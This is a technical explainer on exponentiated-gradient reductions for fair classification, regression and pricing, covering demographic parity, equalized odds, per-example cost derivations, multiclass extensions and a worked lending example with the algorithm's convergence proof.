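# Exponentiated-gradient reductions for group fairness in classification, regression and pricing

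## Background: group fairness and the learning problem it creates

Group fairness requirements compare a model's predictions, or its errors, across groups of people who differ in a *protected attribute* A, a characteristic such as sex or race on which predictions should not depend in a specified way. Exponentiated-gradient reductions train models to meet such requirements. A *reduction* solves a new learning problem by repeatedly calling an algorithm for a standard one. Here the new problem is fair prediction, and the standard one is ordinary training on data in which some examples count more than others. The exponentiated-gradient rule adjusts the fairness penalties between calls. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) developed the method for yes/no decisions in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. Later work extended it to continuous predictions such as risk scores.

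### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

A lender removes race from its data, then trains a model to approve or refuse loan applicants based on income, payment history, loan size and postcode. Postcode often correlates with race, so the model can still approve racial groups at quite different rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call removing the protected attribute "fairness through unawareness". They consider it ineffective because of redundant encodings, which are ways to predict the protected attribute from the remaining features.

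For an insurer's premium there is a formula for what goes wrong. Let Y be the cost of a policyholder's claims and X the features the insurer may use. With full information the best estimate of the cost is E[Y | X, A]. Without A it is E[Y | X], which Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, expand into an average over the groups. For a protected attribute with a few discrete values it reads:

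E[Y | X] = Σₐ E[Y | X, A = a] · P(A = a | X)

The last factor estimates group membership from X. Suppose that people in group a cost 300 a year and people in group b cost 500, and that postcode has no effect on cost within either group. In a postcode where 80% of policyholders belong to group b, the "blind" premium is 0.2 × 300 + 0.8 × 500 = 460. In one where 20% do, it is 340. A policyholder from either group therefore pays 120 more in the first postcode, even though the model does not take A as an input.

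Fitting a model well leads it to guess the protected attribute A, even if nobody programs it to. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes machine-learning models as in effect reconstructing this attribute from neutral features. To test for this, *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) proposes fitting the price regression without A, then adding A and checking whether the coefficient on the suspect variable changes. It describes the New York insurance regulator's rules on proxies as compatible with such a test.

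Disparities can also remain when a model does not infer A. If income predicts repayment in the same way for everyone, and the groups differ in income, then approval rates will differ. Lindholm and colleagues construct a similar insurance example, in which A carries no information about claims once X is known, but the distribution of prices still depends on A. People who agree that an insurer should not infer A may disagree about whether this remaining difference needs correcting.

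### Demographic parity and equalized odds

The training data is a list of triples (X, A, Y). For the lender, X is the applicant's file, A is the protected attribute, and Y is the label, which is 1 if the applicant repaid and 0 if not. A classifier h takes X and returns 1 (approve) or 0 (refuse). X may include A, but A is always listed separately because training uses it to measure disparities, even when the finished classifier does not use it.

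*Demographic parity* requires predictions to be statistically independent of the protected attribute. For a yes/no decision that comes to

P[h(X) = 1 | A = a] = P[h(X) = 1] for every group a,

so that every group has the same selection rate. Some papers call it statistical parity. Agarwal and colleagues describe it as a stronger version of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule", under which each group's selection rate must reach at least 80% of the highest group's rate.

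With yes/no decisions, the selection rate is the average prediction and also determines the whole distribution of predictions, so requiring equal averages is the same as requiring equal distributions. But when the prediction is a number such as a premium, two groups can have the same average even though one of them contains nearly all the very high and very low prices. *Mean parity* here means the weaker requirement, that the average prediction is the same in every group.

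*Equalized odds*, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, requires independence only among people with the same true outcome:

P[h(X) = 1 | A = a, Y = y] = P[h(X) = 1 | Y = y] for every group a and each outcome y.

Under equalized odds, the chance of approval among applicants who would repay is the same in every group, and the same holds among those who would default. Approval rates may differ between groups, but only because repayment rates differ.

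In a hypothetical example, 80 of the 100 applicants in group a would repay, compared with 40 of the 100 in group b.

| Decision rule | Selection rate, a | Selection rate, b | Repayers approved, a / b | Defaulters approved, a / b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect prediction | 80% | 40% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Imperfect, same error rates in both groups | 76% | 48% | 90% / 90% | 20% / 20% |
| Perfect in a, lottery in b | 80% | 80% | 100% / 80% | 0% / 80% |

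Only the lottery satisfies demographic parity, even though the lender judges applicants in group a on their merits and approves applicants in group b at random. Hardt and colleagues point out that something like this can happen without ill will, when the lender has little training data on one group. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a malicious version, in which a firm picks unqualified members of a group so that it can use their poor results to justify turning the group away later.

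Perfect prediction violates demographic parity because repayment rates differ between the groups. It also fails the four-fifths rule, since 40% is half of 80%. By contrast, equalized odds permits perfect prediction and the imperfect rule with equal error rates, but forbids the lottery.

Demographic parity still has uses. Dwork and colleagues, who argue against it as a general definition of fairness, grant that it neutralises redundant encodings. They also describe how, without it, a hostile lender can target a minority whose members nearly all fall into one credit tier. By replacing that tier's ordinary offer with an insulting one, the lender can drive away most of the minority while keeping most other customers.

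Equalized odds has its own weakness because it assumes that the recorded outcome Y is correct. Hardt and colleagues also prove that a test using only the joint statistics of outcome, prediction and group cannot distinguish certain situations that people would intuitively judge differently, a limit that applies to both definitions. When outcomes are continuous, comparing groups at a given outcome is also difficult in practice. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) note in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* that each true value may occur only once in the data, which leaves almost nothing to compare.

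### Before, during or after training

Researchers usually sort fairness methods by when they intervene. Pre-processing alters the training data, in-processing alters the training itself, and *post-processing* changes a trained model's predictions to meet a fairness constraint without retraining it. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, surveyed 341 publications and found 123 that used pre-processing, 212 that used in-processing and 56 that used post-processing, with some using more than one. Some methods fit more than one category. The online text *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning* gives the example of resampling the data, which can count as both pre-processing and constrained training. The reduction also has features of both, because it acts during training but gives an unmodified algorithm a differently weighted data set in each round.

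Agarwal and colleagues designed their method to address limitations they saw in earlier ones. Some researchers had built fairness into particular learning algorithms, which limited each method to one family of models, such as support vector machines. These methods often replaced the fairness definition with a looser one, such as requiring only that the prediction be uncorrelated with the attribute. Their guarantees typically held only under strong assumptions about the data.

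Other researchers had treated the learning algorithm as a black box, changing either its training data (pre-processing) or its predictions (post-processing). Pre-processing methods typically looked for one transformed data set that would suit every algorithm, but in the 2018 experiments, classifiers trained this way often remained substantially unfair. Post-processing had provable guarantees and covered more definitions of fairness, but it could miss the most accurate fair classifier and needed the protected attribute at prediction time. Hardt and colleagues' method computes the corrected decision from only the original model's output and A, so a lender without an applicant's race on file cannot use it.

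The reduction requires A in the training data but not afterwards. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, a 2018 conference paper, uses the term "disparate learning processes" for methods of this type, which use the sensitive feature in training but produce a classifier that does not take it as an input. A lender with no record of A even for past customers cannot use the reduction, and Agarwal and colleagues list that case as an open problem.

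### Constraints, multipliers and games

The lender's task is now a constrained minimisation. Among the available classifiers, find the one with the lowest error whose fairness violation stays within a tolerated amount, the *slack* ε:

minimise err(h) subject to violation(h) ≤ ε.

Ordinary training algorithms have no way to impose such a condition. They minimize a sum of losses, one for each example, whereas a gap in selection rates is a property of whole groups.

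A Lagrange *multiplier* gets round this by turning the condition into a price. It is a non-negative penalty weight λ, and the quantity to minimise becomes

err(h) + λ · (violation(h) − ε).

Suppose a lender has only two classifiers and tolerates a gap of 5 percentage points between the groups' selection rates. The accurate classifier errs on 10% of applicants and leaves a gap of 40 points. The even one errs on 16% and leaves no gap. Their penalised scores are 0.10 + 0.35λ and 0.16 − 0.05λ, which are equal at λ = 0.15. The accurate classifier has the lower score below that value, and the even one has the lower score above it.

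At the crossing point the two classifiers tie, and the lender can mix them. Using the accurate classifier for a random eighth of applicants and the even one for the rest gives an expected gap of exactly 5 points and an error of 15.25%, compared with 16% for the only single classifier within the limit. This is why the reduction returns a probability distribution over models. The multiplier at that point is the rate at which tolerating a larger gap reduces error, here 0.15 points of error for each extra point of gap.

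The remaining problem is to find the right λ. Berk and colleagues chose it by hand. They added a weighted unfairness penalty to linear and logistic regression, refitted the model for many weights and plotted accuracy against fairness. As the weight grows, the model's predictions approach a constant. This method works well enough with one penalty, but with several groups there are several constraints, each with its own multiplier, and the number of combinations to try grows quickly.

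The reduction instead treats the search as a two-player zero-sum game. The model player picks a classifier, or a mixture of classifiers, to minimise the penalised error above, and the multiplier player picks λ to maximise it. If the model breaks the constraint, the multiplier player gains by raising λ. If the model satisfies the constraint with room to spare, the multiplier player's best choice is λ = 0. If λ can go high enough, the penalty for a violation outweighs any reduction in error. At the equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing their choice alone, the mixture then has the lowest error the constraint allows. Agarwal and colleagues cap the total penalty weight at a bound B and stop at a near-equilibrium, so their algorithm approximates this solution.

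### Where the method came from

In *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1996) give a method for finding such an equilibrium. They start from John von Neumann's minmax theorem: if both players may randomise, the outcome is the same whichever of them commits first. They then repeat the game. One player keeps a weight on every option and plays each option with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the player multiplies each option's weight by a factor, which is smaller for options that would have lost more.

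With n options, T rounds and losses between 0 and 1, this player's average loss exceeds that of the best fixed mixture in hindsight by at most √(2 ln n / T) + ln n / T. For 10 options and 1,000 rounds, that is about 0.07. If the opponent plays its best reply in every round, the two players' average strategies approximately solve the game. In the fairness reduction, the multiplier player keeps the weights, one for each constraint. The model player computes its best reply with a single run of the *base learner*, the ordinary training algorithm that the reduction calls.

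Agarwal and colleagues cite Kivinen and Warmuth's *Exponentiated Gradient versus Gradient Descent for Linear Predictors* (1997) for the weight update. Gradient descent corrects a weight by subtracting a multiple of the error's slope. *Exponentiated gradient* multiplies the weight by an exponential function of that slope, then rescales all the weights to sum to one. Kivinen and Warmuth were predicting numbers from many inputs, most of them irrelevant. When the number of irrelevant inputs doubled, the loss of a variant that also allows negative weights rose by only a constant amount. The reduction puts the constraint violations in the exponent, so the penalty on a badly violated constraint grows fast.

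Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2017) first presented the fairness reduction at a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. By the time the full classification paper appeared in 2018, other researchers had already extended the reduction to more general objectives and to protected groups formed from combinations of attributes. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, moved from yes/no decisions to real-valued predictions because lenders and employers often want a score to weigh for themselves, and many resist software that makes the decision. They treated two requirements, demographic parity for the whole distribution of scores and a cap on the average error in each group. For demographic parity, they divided the range of scores into a grid so that they could apply the 2018 reduction again.

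## From a fairness rule to costs on training examples

Agarwal and colleagues turn a fairness rule about whole groups into costs on individual training examples. They write the rule as a list of linear inequalities, then divide the penalty for breaking each inequality among the people whose predictions appear in it. This gives each person in the training data one cost for approval and another for refusal.

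### Writing the rule as inequalities

Every fairness rule that the reduction accepts has the form

Mμ(h) ≤ c.

The vector μ(h) lists averages that describe how the classifier h treats various sets of people. The matrix M holds fixed coefficients for adding and subtracting those averages, with one row per inequality, and c lists the limits. Each average is

μ_j(h) = E[g_j(X, A, Y, h(X)) | S_j],

where S_j is the set of people to average over and g_j is a number between 0 and 1 for each person. The number g_j may depend on the prediction. The set S_j may depend on people's features, groups and outcomes, but not on the classifier.

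For demographic parity, g_j is the prediction, so each average is a selection rate. With two groups, there are three rates, μ_a, μ_b and the rate for everyone, μ_all. Demographic parity requires μ_a = μ_all and μ_b = μ_all, and each equation becomes a pair of inequalities. Suppose 60% of applicants belong to group a and 40% to group b, and a classifier approves 50% of group a and 30% of group b. It then approves 42% of all applicants, and two of the four inequalities fail.

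| Inequality | Row of M (for μ_a, μ_b, μ_all) | Left-hand side in the example |
|---|---|---|
| μ_a − μ_all ≤ 0 | 1, 0, −1 | 0.08 (fails) |
| μ_all − μ_a ≤ 0 | −1, 0, 1 | −0.08 |
| μ_b − μ_all ≤ 0 | 0, 1, −1 | −0.12 |
| μ_all − μ_b ≤ 0 | 0, −1, 1 | 0.12 (fails) |

Replacing the zeros on the right with a positive slack ε allows small violations. Each inequality compares one group with everyone, so the slack limits a group's distance from the overall rate rather than the gap between the two groups. Group b is smaller and lies further from the overall rate, at a distance equal to 60% of the gap, so a slack of 0.05 lets the two selection rates differ by up to 8.3 percentage points. Each inequality can also have its own slack. A lender who only wants to stop group b from falling behind can set the slack on the other three inequalities to 1, which removes those limits because two rates can't differ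 by more than 1.

Equalized odds repeats the pattern for repayers and defaulters separately. Write μ_a1 for the share of group a's repayers whom the classifier approves, and μ_all1 for the share among all repayers. The conditions for repayers are

μ_a1 − μ_all1 ≤ 0, μ_all1 − μ_a1 ≤ 0, μ_b1 − μ_all1 ≤ 0, μ_all1 − μ_b1 ≤ 0,

and four more with 0 in place of 1 cover the defaulters. Keeping only the four for repayers gives equality of opportunity, a weaker rule from the paper that introduced equalized odds. A different g_j gives other rules again. If g_j is 1 when the prediction is correct and 0 when it is wrong, the inequalities require equal accuracy in every group.

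### Mixtures, and the rules that do not fit

The reduction's output, a *randomised classifier* Q, is a mixture from which the lender draws one classifier for each prediction. Random decisions have drawbacks of their own, but they simplify the mathematics a great deal. The error and the averages of the mixture are

err(Q) = Σ Q(h) · err(h) and μ_j(Q) = Σ Q(h) · μ_j(h),

summing over the classifiers h. Both are linear in the probabilities Q(h), so finding the best mixture means minimising one weighted sum while keeping several others below their limits.

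This linearity is also why each equation is split into two signed inequalities. Suppose one classifier favours group a by 10 points and another favours group b by 10 points. An equal mixture of the two has a gap of 0, which is the average of their signed differences, +10 and −10, but not of their absolute gaps, which are both 10.

The formula for μ_j(Q) holds only if S_j is the same set of people whichever classifier the lender draws. Some well-known fairness rules don't meet this condition. One is predictive parity, which *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) defines as an equal probability of success in each protected group given a positive prediction. For the lender, this means that the same share of approved applicants repays in every group, but the set of approved applicants changes with the classifier. Another is calibration, which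 requires that, in every group, the people who receive a given score turn out positive at the rate the score indicates. It fails the condition because who receives that score depends on the model.

An example shows the damage. Take two classifiers that both satisfy predictive parity:

- The first approves 100 people from group a and 20 from group b, and 90% of those approved repay in each group.
- The second approves 20 people from group a and 100 from group b, and 50% of those approved repay in each group.

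Mixing the two classifiers breaks the rule, even though each obeys it on its own. A lender who uses each classifier for a random half of applicants approves 60 people from each group on average. Of those 60, 50 repay in group a (83%), but only 34 repay in group b (57%).

There is a way round this, which Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, worked out. Instead of comparing the groups with each other, they give every group the same fixed limits. One such limit might be that at least 60% of approved applicants repay. Multiplying out the denominator turns this into

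P[Y = 1, h(X) = 1 | A = a] ≥ 0.6 · P[h(X) = 1 | A = a].

Both sides now average over all of group a, approved or not, so the inequality is linear and would fit the form Mμ(h) ≤ c.

However, nobody knows in advance which limits to use, so the algorithm has to try a series of them. Suppose the lender wants the lowest group's repayment rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's, with a tolerance of 0.01. The algorithm may then have to solve 80 separate problems. One requires every group's rate to lie between 60% and 76.25%, and the next between 61% and 77.5%. With two such rules at once, the number rises to around 10,000. Zeng and colleagues found that enforcing predictive parity may also lead to unfairness within a group when a model performs much better on some groups than on others.

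### From the Lagrangian to a cost for each person

With the rule in linear form, each inequality k gets its own multiplier λ_k ≥ 0. The quantity that the model player minimises and the multiplier player maximises is the Lagrangian

L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + Σ λ_k · ([Mμ(Q)]_k − c_k),

where the sum runs over the inequalities, c_k includes the slack, and the training data supply the error and the averages. The exponentiated-gradient update sets the multipliers, so the model player can take them as given. Because L is linear in Q, no mixture can score better than its best member. A single classifier is therefore always a best reply, and the terms λ_k c_k are the same for every classifier and drop out.

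For demographic parity each group has two multipliers, one for a selection rate that is too high and one for a rate that is too low. Only their difference matters. Call it the net multiplier, λ_a for group a and λ_b for group b. It is positive when the penalty pushes the group's approvals down and negative when it pushes them up. The total penalty is

λ_a(μ_a − μ_all) + λ_b(μ_b − μ_all).

Now consider what one approval does to this sum. Let n be the number of training examples and p_a the share of them in group a. Approving one more member of group a raises μ_a by 1/(n·p_a) and μ_all by 1/n. The penalty therefore changes by δ_a/n, where

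δ_a = λ_a/p_a − (λ_a + λ_b).

The formula for δ_b has the same shape. One extra mistake adds 1/n to the error rate, so δ_a measures the fairness charge for an approval in units of mistakes. A refusal has no fairness charge, because only approvals enter the selection rates. Each person's two costs are therefore

C₀ = 1{Y ≠ 0} for a refusal and C₁ = 1{Y ≠ 1} + δ_A for an approval,

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and δ_A is the charge for that person's group. *Cost-sensitive classification* is the name for this kind of problem, in which each training example carries its own cost for each possible prediction. The classifier with the lowest total cost is exactly the one that minimises the Lagrangian.

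Dividing by p_a gives members of small groups larger charges or credits, because each member has a larger effect on the group's rate. The charges also balance (p_a·δ_a + p_b·δ_b = 0), as they should, because a lender who approves everyone satisfies demographic parity and should incur no penalty.

The same steps work for any rule of the form Mμ(h) ≤ c. The cost of giving person i the prediction ŷ is

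1{Y_i ≠ ŷ} + Σ (M_kj · λ_k / p_j) · g_j(X_i, A_i, Y_i, ŷ),

summing over every inequality k and every set S_j that contains person i, with p_j the share of the training data in S_j. Predictive parity fails here for a second time. Its p_j would be the share of applicants whom the classifier approves, and the algorithm needs that number before it has a classifier. The first term is easier to change. A lender who loses more by approving a defaulter than by refusing a repayer can put those losses in place of the simple count of mistakes.

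### Weights and labels: a worked example

With 60% of people in group a and 40% in group b, as before, suppose the net multipliers are λ_a = 0.3 and λ_b = −0.3. They add up to zero, so δ_a = 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 and δ_b = −0.3/0.4 = −0.75. Approving someone from group a therefore adds a penalty of half a mistake, while approving someone from group b subtracts three-quarters of a mistake.

Most software accepts one label and one weight per example instead of two costs, so the costs must be converted. The label is the prediction with the lower cost, and the weight is |C₀ − C₁|, the extra cost of the other prediction. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with the multipliers doubled to 0.6 and −0.6, which doubles the charges to 1 and −1.5.

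| Applicant | C₀ | C₁ | Label and weight | Label and weight, multipliers doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayer, group a | 1 | 0.5 | approve, 0.5 | either, 0 |
| Defaulter, group a | 0 | 1.5 | refuse, 1.5 | refuse, 2 |
| Repayer, group b | 1 | −0.75 | approve, 1.75 | approve, 2.5 |
| Defaulter, group b | 0 | 0.25 | refuse, 0.25 | approve, 0.5 |

Without multipliers, every weight would be 1. With the multipliers at ±0.3, the labels still match whether each person repaid, and only the weights change. Refusing a repayer from group b now counts three and a half times as much as refusing one from group a, while approving a defaulter from group b counts a sixth as much as approving one from group a.

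Doubling the multipliers changes some of the training labels. The credit for approving someone from group b now exceeds the penalty for a misclassification, so group b's defaulters are labelled "approve". Group a's repayers have a weight of zero, so they have no effect on training. At ±0.9 the charges are 1.5 and −2.25, and everyone in group a is labelled "refuse" and everyone in group b "approve", regardless of repayment. The base learner then learns to predict the protected attribute from X.

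Under equalized odds the charge depends on the outcome as well as the group:

C₁ = 1{Y ≠ 1} + λ_AY/p_AY − (λ_aY + λ_bY)/p_Y,

where p_AY is the share of the data with that person's group and outcome, and p_Y is the share with that outcome. Suppose that 80% of group a and 40% of group b repay, so that group a's repayers make up 48% of the data and group b's make up 16%. Put the same net multipliers of 0.3 and −0.3 on the repayers of groups a and b, and none on the defaulters. The charges are 0.625 for group a's repayers and −1.875 for group b's, so their weights become 0.375 and 2.875. Defaulters keep a weight of 1 in both groups. Group b's repayers get a larger credit than under demographic parity because there are fewer of them to share it.

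### What the base learner needs to know

Agarwal and colleagues present it as an advantage that the base learner does not need access to the fairness definition or the protected attribute. This is accurate as a description of the software. The base learner receives features, labels and weights, and the surrounding program handles everything specific to fairness, so a lender could switch from demographic parity to equalized odds without changing the learner's code.

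The base learner must accept weights. Fairlearn, a Python library that implements the reduction, lists this requirement in the *Mitigation* chapter of its user guide, which says that the library uses signed weights "to relabel and reweight samples". Descriptions of the method as reweighting alone leave out the flipped labels. For yes/no decisions, Fairlearn also requires the labels and predictions to be 0 or 1.

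Whether the trained model is ignorant of group membership is another matter. Suppose the base learner could estimate every probability perfectly. It would approve an applicant with features x whenever approval has the lower expected cost, which works out as

P(Y = 1 | X = x) > (1 + δ(x))/2.

Here δ(x) is the average of δ_a and δ_b, weighted by the probability that someone with features x belongs to each group. If X includes the protected attribute, δ_a = 0.5 and δ_b = −0.75 give cut-offs of 75% for group a and 12.5% for group b.

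If X leaves out the protected attribute, δ(x) depends on proxies for it, such as postcode. In a postcode where 80% of applicants belong to group b, δ(x) = 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.75 = −0.5, and the cut-off is 25%. In a postcode where 20% of applicants belong to group b, δ(x) = 0.25 and the cut-off is 62.5%. An applicant with a 50% chance of repaying gets the loan in the first postcode but not in the second, regardless of group.

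Formulas for the most accurate fair classifier have the same structure. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives one for demographic parity that adjusts each class's probability by a term containing P(A = a | X = x), the probability that a person with features x belongs to group a. Celis and colleagues derive a cut-off that depends on the same probability. So the base learner needs no instructions about fairness, but it can reduce its weighted error by inferring each person's group. The same inference can reduce error in unconstrained training, but the reduction uses it to offset a disparity between the groups. Someone who objects to any use of proxies for group membership would still object to this one.

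The derivation also assumes that the base learner finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error. Common algorithms do not quite do this. Logistic regression, which Agarwal and colleagues used in their experiments, minimises a smoother loss instead, so the classifier it returns in each round is only approximately the best one.

### Many classes and several rules at once

Lenders often have more than two options, such as offering standard terms, offering a higher interest rate, or refusing. Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, extend the reduction to decisions like this and let it enforce several fairness rules together. *Consistent Multiclass Algorithms for Complex Metrics and Constraints* (2022) had already set out a general framework that also handles many classes by calling a cost-sensitive learner, and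 had shown how to add fairness constraints for multiple subgroups. The 2026 method is closer to the original algorithm.

Its version of demographic parity does not single out one class as the favourable one. Each group must have the same chance of every result:

P[h(X) = k | A = a] = P[h(X) = k] for every group a and every class k.

To build the constraints, Boubekraoui and colleagues take one class at a time and replace the prediction with an indicator that is 1 if the classifier chooses that class and 0 otherwise. The same four inequalities as in the yes/no case then constrain the indicator's averages over each of the two groups and over everyone. The four rows of coefficients form a block, and the full matrix M repeats this block along its diagonal, once per class, with zeros elsewhere. Equalized odds uses one block for every combination of true class and predicted class. A third option,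 Combined Parity, includes both sets of blocks.

| Rule | Blocks for m classes | Inequalities, 2 classes | 3 classes | 5 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | m | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Equalized odds | m² | 16 | 36 | 100 |
| Combined Parity | m + m² | 24 | 48 | 120 |

With two classes half of these inequalities are redundant, because a group's refusal rate is fixed once its approval rate is known.

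Combined Parity is very demanding when the groups have different outcome rates. Suppose again that 80% of group a and 40% of group b repay, and that the lender makes yes/no decisions. Equalized odds gives both groups the same approval rate t among repayers and the same rate f among defaulters. The selection rates are then 0.8t + 0.2f and 0.4t + 0.6f, which are equal only if t = f, meaning that repayers and defaulters are equally likely to be approved. If equalized odds holds exactly but the selection rates may differ by up to 5 percentage points, repayers can be at most 12.5 points more likely than defaulters to be approved.

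Agarwal and colleagues warned that their guarantees become vacuous if a user combines contradictory definitions. Demographic parity and equalized odds do not quite contradict each other, since approving everyone satisfies both. But a guarantee of finding the most accurate classifier that satisfies both is of little use if that classifier's decisions are nearly random. How useful Combined Parity is for yes/no decisions therefore depends on the slack. With three or more classes, the two rules together leave more room for informative predictions.

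In the training step, each example now has a score for every class, starting at +1 for the true class and −1 for the others, plus a fairness adjustment that depends on the multipliers. The class with the highest score becomes the training label. If no score is positive, the original label stays. The example's weight is the largest absolute value among its scores, and the algorithm then rescales all the weights to average 1. Labels can flip here as well. Boubekraoui and colleagues cap the total of the multipliers at 20 in most of their experiments, and in the lending example a total of 1.2 was enough to flip the labels of group b's defaulters.

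The printed formula has the wrong sign unless "contribution" has the opposite sign from the constraint. The formula adds each multiplier times the example's contribution to the constraint, but the 2018 costs imply subtracting it, because a high score favours a class and a contribution to a violation should lower the score. With the sign as printed, a repayer from group b in the worked example would score 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 for approval instead of 1.75, and the penalty would widen the gap between the groups.

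A single label and weight also lose information when there are more than two classes. Suppose an applicant's adjusted scores are 0.5 for standard terms, 0.4 for the higher rate and −2 for refusal. The training label is "standard terms" and the weight is 2. The base learner then receives the same penalty of 2 for predicting the higher rate, which scores only 0.1 below standard terms, as for predicting refusal, which scores 2.5 below. The convergence theorem of Boubekraoui and colleagues allows the base learner's response to fall short of the best one by some amount τ, and adds τ to the error of the final result. Any loss from reducing the scores to one label and weight is therefore included in τ, which the theorem does not bound.

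Zhang and colleagues avoid this loss in a closely related method. For each group, their table has a separate number for every pair of true and predicted class, and they use a whole row of it as weights in the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for training neural networks to output probabilities. Some of the numbers can be negative, so they add the same constant to all of them, which does not change which class ranks highest. They prove that the model with the lowest expected loss predicts the class that the Lagrangian requires. However, the base learner must be able to train on this particular loss, whereas the 2018 reduction works with any classifier that accepts weights.

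## The exponentiated-gradient loop and its guarantees

The previous section took the multipliers in the costs as given. Algorithm 1 of Agarwal and colleagues finds them iteratively. It trains a classifier, measures which fairness inequalities the classifier violates, raises the multipliers on those inequalities and trains again. The user supplies the data, the inequalities and three numbers: a cap B on the sum of the multipliers, a tolerance ν that determines when the algorithm stops, and a learning rate η that sets how far each round's violations move the multipliers.

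### One round of the algorithm

The algorithm keeps a score θ_k for each inequality k, starting at zero. Round t has five steps:

1. Turn the scores into multipliers: λ_k = B · exp(θ_k) / (1 + Σ exp(θ_j)), where the sum runs over all the inequalities.
2. Turn the multipliers into costs and call the base learner, which returns a classifier h_t.
3. Update the averages. Q̂_t is the mixture that gives h_1, …, h_t equal probability, and λ̂_t is the mean of the multipliers so far.
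4. Compute the gap ν_t, which measures how far Q̂_t and λ̂_t are from an equilibrium. If ν_t ≤ ν, stop and return Q̂_t.
5. Otherwise add η · ([Mμ(h_t)]_k − c_k) to each score θ_k and start the next round.

The 1 in the denominator of step 1 represents an extra "no penalty" option whose score is always zero. This option receives whatever part of B the inequalities don't use. If every inequality holds with a margin, all the scores turn negative and the multipliers shrink towards zero.

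Step 5 uses only the latest classifier's violations, but the scores add up over the rounds. Because the averages μ are linear in the mixture, the scores after t rounds equal ηt times the violations of Q̂_t. The next multipliers therefore depend on how unfair the whole mixture is so far.

The gap in step 4 is the most that either player could gain by changing its choice alone. For the model player, the algorithm calls the base learner a second time, with the average multipliers λ̂_t, and checks how much the new classifier would lower the Lagrangian L. The multiplier player needs no training, because its best reply to Q̂_t is to put all of B on the most violated inequality, or to set every multiplier to zero if Q̂_t violates none. When neither gain exceeds ν, the pair (Q̂_t, λ̂_t) is a ν-*approximate saddle point*.

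### Four rounds on ten applicants

Suppose a lender has six applicants from group a, of whom four repay, and four from group b, of whom one repays. The slack ε is 0.05, η = 2 and B = 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the base learner can tell all ten people apart.

In the first round every score is zero, so each of the four demographic-parity multipliers is 2/5 = 0.4. The multipliers on opposite inequalities cancel, so no one's costs change and the base learner trains as usual. It approves exactly the applicants who repay, who are 4 of 6 in group a (67%), 1 of 4 in group b (25%) and half of all applicants. The update then runs as follows.

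| Inequality | Violation beyond the slack | New score | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ_a − μ_all ≤ 0.05 | 0.117 | 0.233 | 0.510 |
| μ_all − μ_a ≤ 0.05 | −0.217 | −0.433 | 0.262 |
| μ_b − μ_all ≤ 0.05 | −0.300 | −0.600 | 0.222 |
| μ_all − μ_b ≤ 0.05 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.603 |

The net multipliers are about 0.25 for group a and −0.38 for group b. By the formula in the previous section, approving someone from group a now carries a charge of about 0.55 (δ_a ≈ 0.55), and approving someone from group b carries a credit of about 0.82 (δ_b ≈ −0.82).

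| Round | δ_a | δ_b | Approved in a | Approved in b | Gap ν_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.55 | −0.82 | 4 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.98 | −1.47 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.62 | −0.93 | 4 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0.18 |

In round 2 the credit for group b is still below 1, the penalty for a mistake, so the base learner returns the same classifier and the algorithm adds the same violations to the scores again. In round 3 the credit exceeds 1, so the labels of group b's defaulters flip to "approve" and the classifier accepts everyone in group b. Group b now has the higher acceptance rate, so the scores move back and round 4 repeats the first classifier.

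Neither classifier is acceptable alone, since the first leaves group b 42 points behind group a and the second puts it 33 points ahead. The best mixture uses the first with probability 5/9 and the second with probability 4/9. It approves 67% of group a and 58% of group b, a difference that just meets the slack, and errs on 13.3% of applicants. The best single classifier within the slack errs on 20%. After four rounds, the loop's weights are 3/4 and 1/4, so it has not yet reached the best mixture. The gap also rose between rounds 3 and 4, which can happen when adding a classifier moves the average in the wrong direction.

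### Why the averages approach an equilibrium

The proof combines two facts. One is that each h_t is the best reply to that round's multipliers. The other is a guarantee like Freund and Schapire's for repeated games, which holds even if an opponent picks the violations to do damage. Over T rounds, the changing multipliers collect at most R less penalty per round than the best fixed multipliers within the cap, where

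R = B · log(|K| + 1) / (ηT) + ηρ²B.

Here |K| is the number of inequalities, log is the natural logarithm, and ρ is the largest absolute value of any entry of Mμ(h) − c over all classifiers h in the family.

Take the multiplier player first. For any fixed λ,

L(Q̂, λ) ≤ average of L(h_t, λ_t) + R ≤ L(Q̂, λ̂) + R.

The first step is the guarantee. The second step holds because h_t was the best response to λ_t, so replacing h_t with the mixture Q̂ cannot lower L. Switching from λ̂ to any other λ therefore raises L by at most R.

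For the model player, take any mixture Q. Then

L(Q, λ̂) ≥ average of L(h_t, λ_t) ≥ L(Q̂, λ̂) − R.

This time the best-reply property gives the first step, and the guarantee, with λ̂ as the fixed choice, gives the second. Both players' possible gains are thus at most R, and after t rounds

ν_t ≤ B · log(|K| + 1) / (ηt) + ηρ²B.

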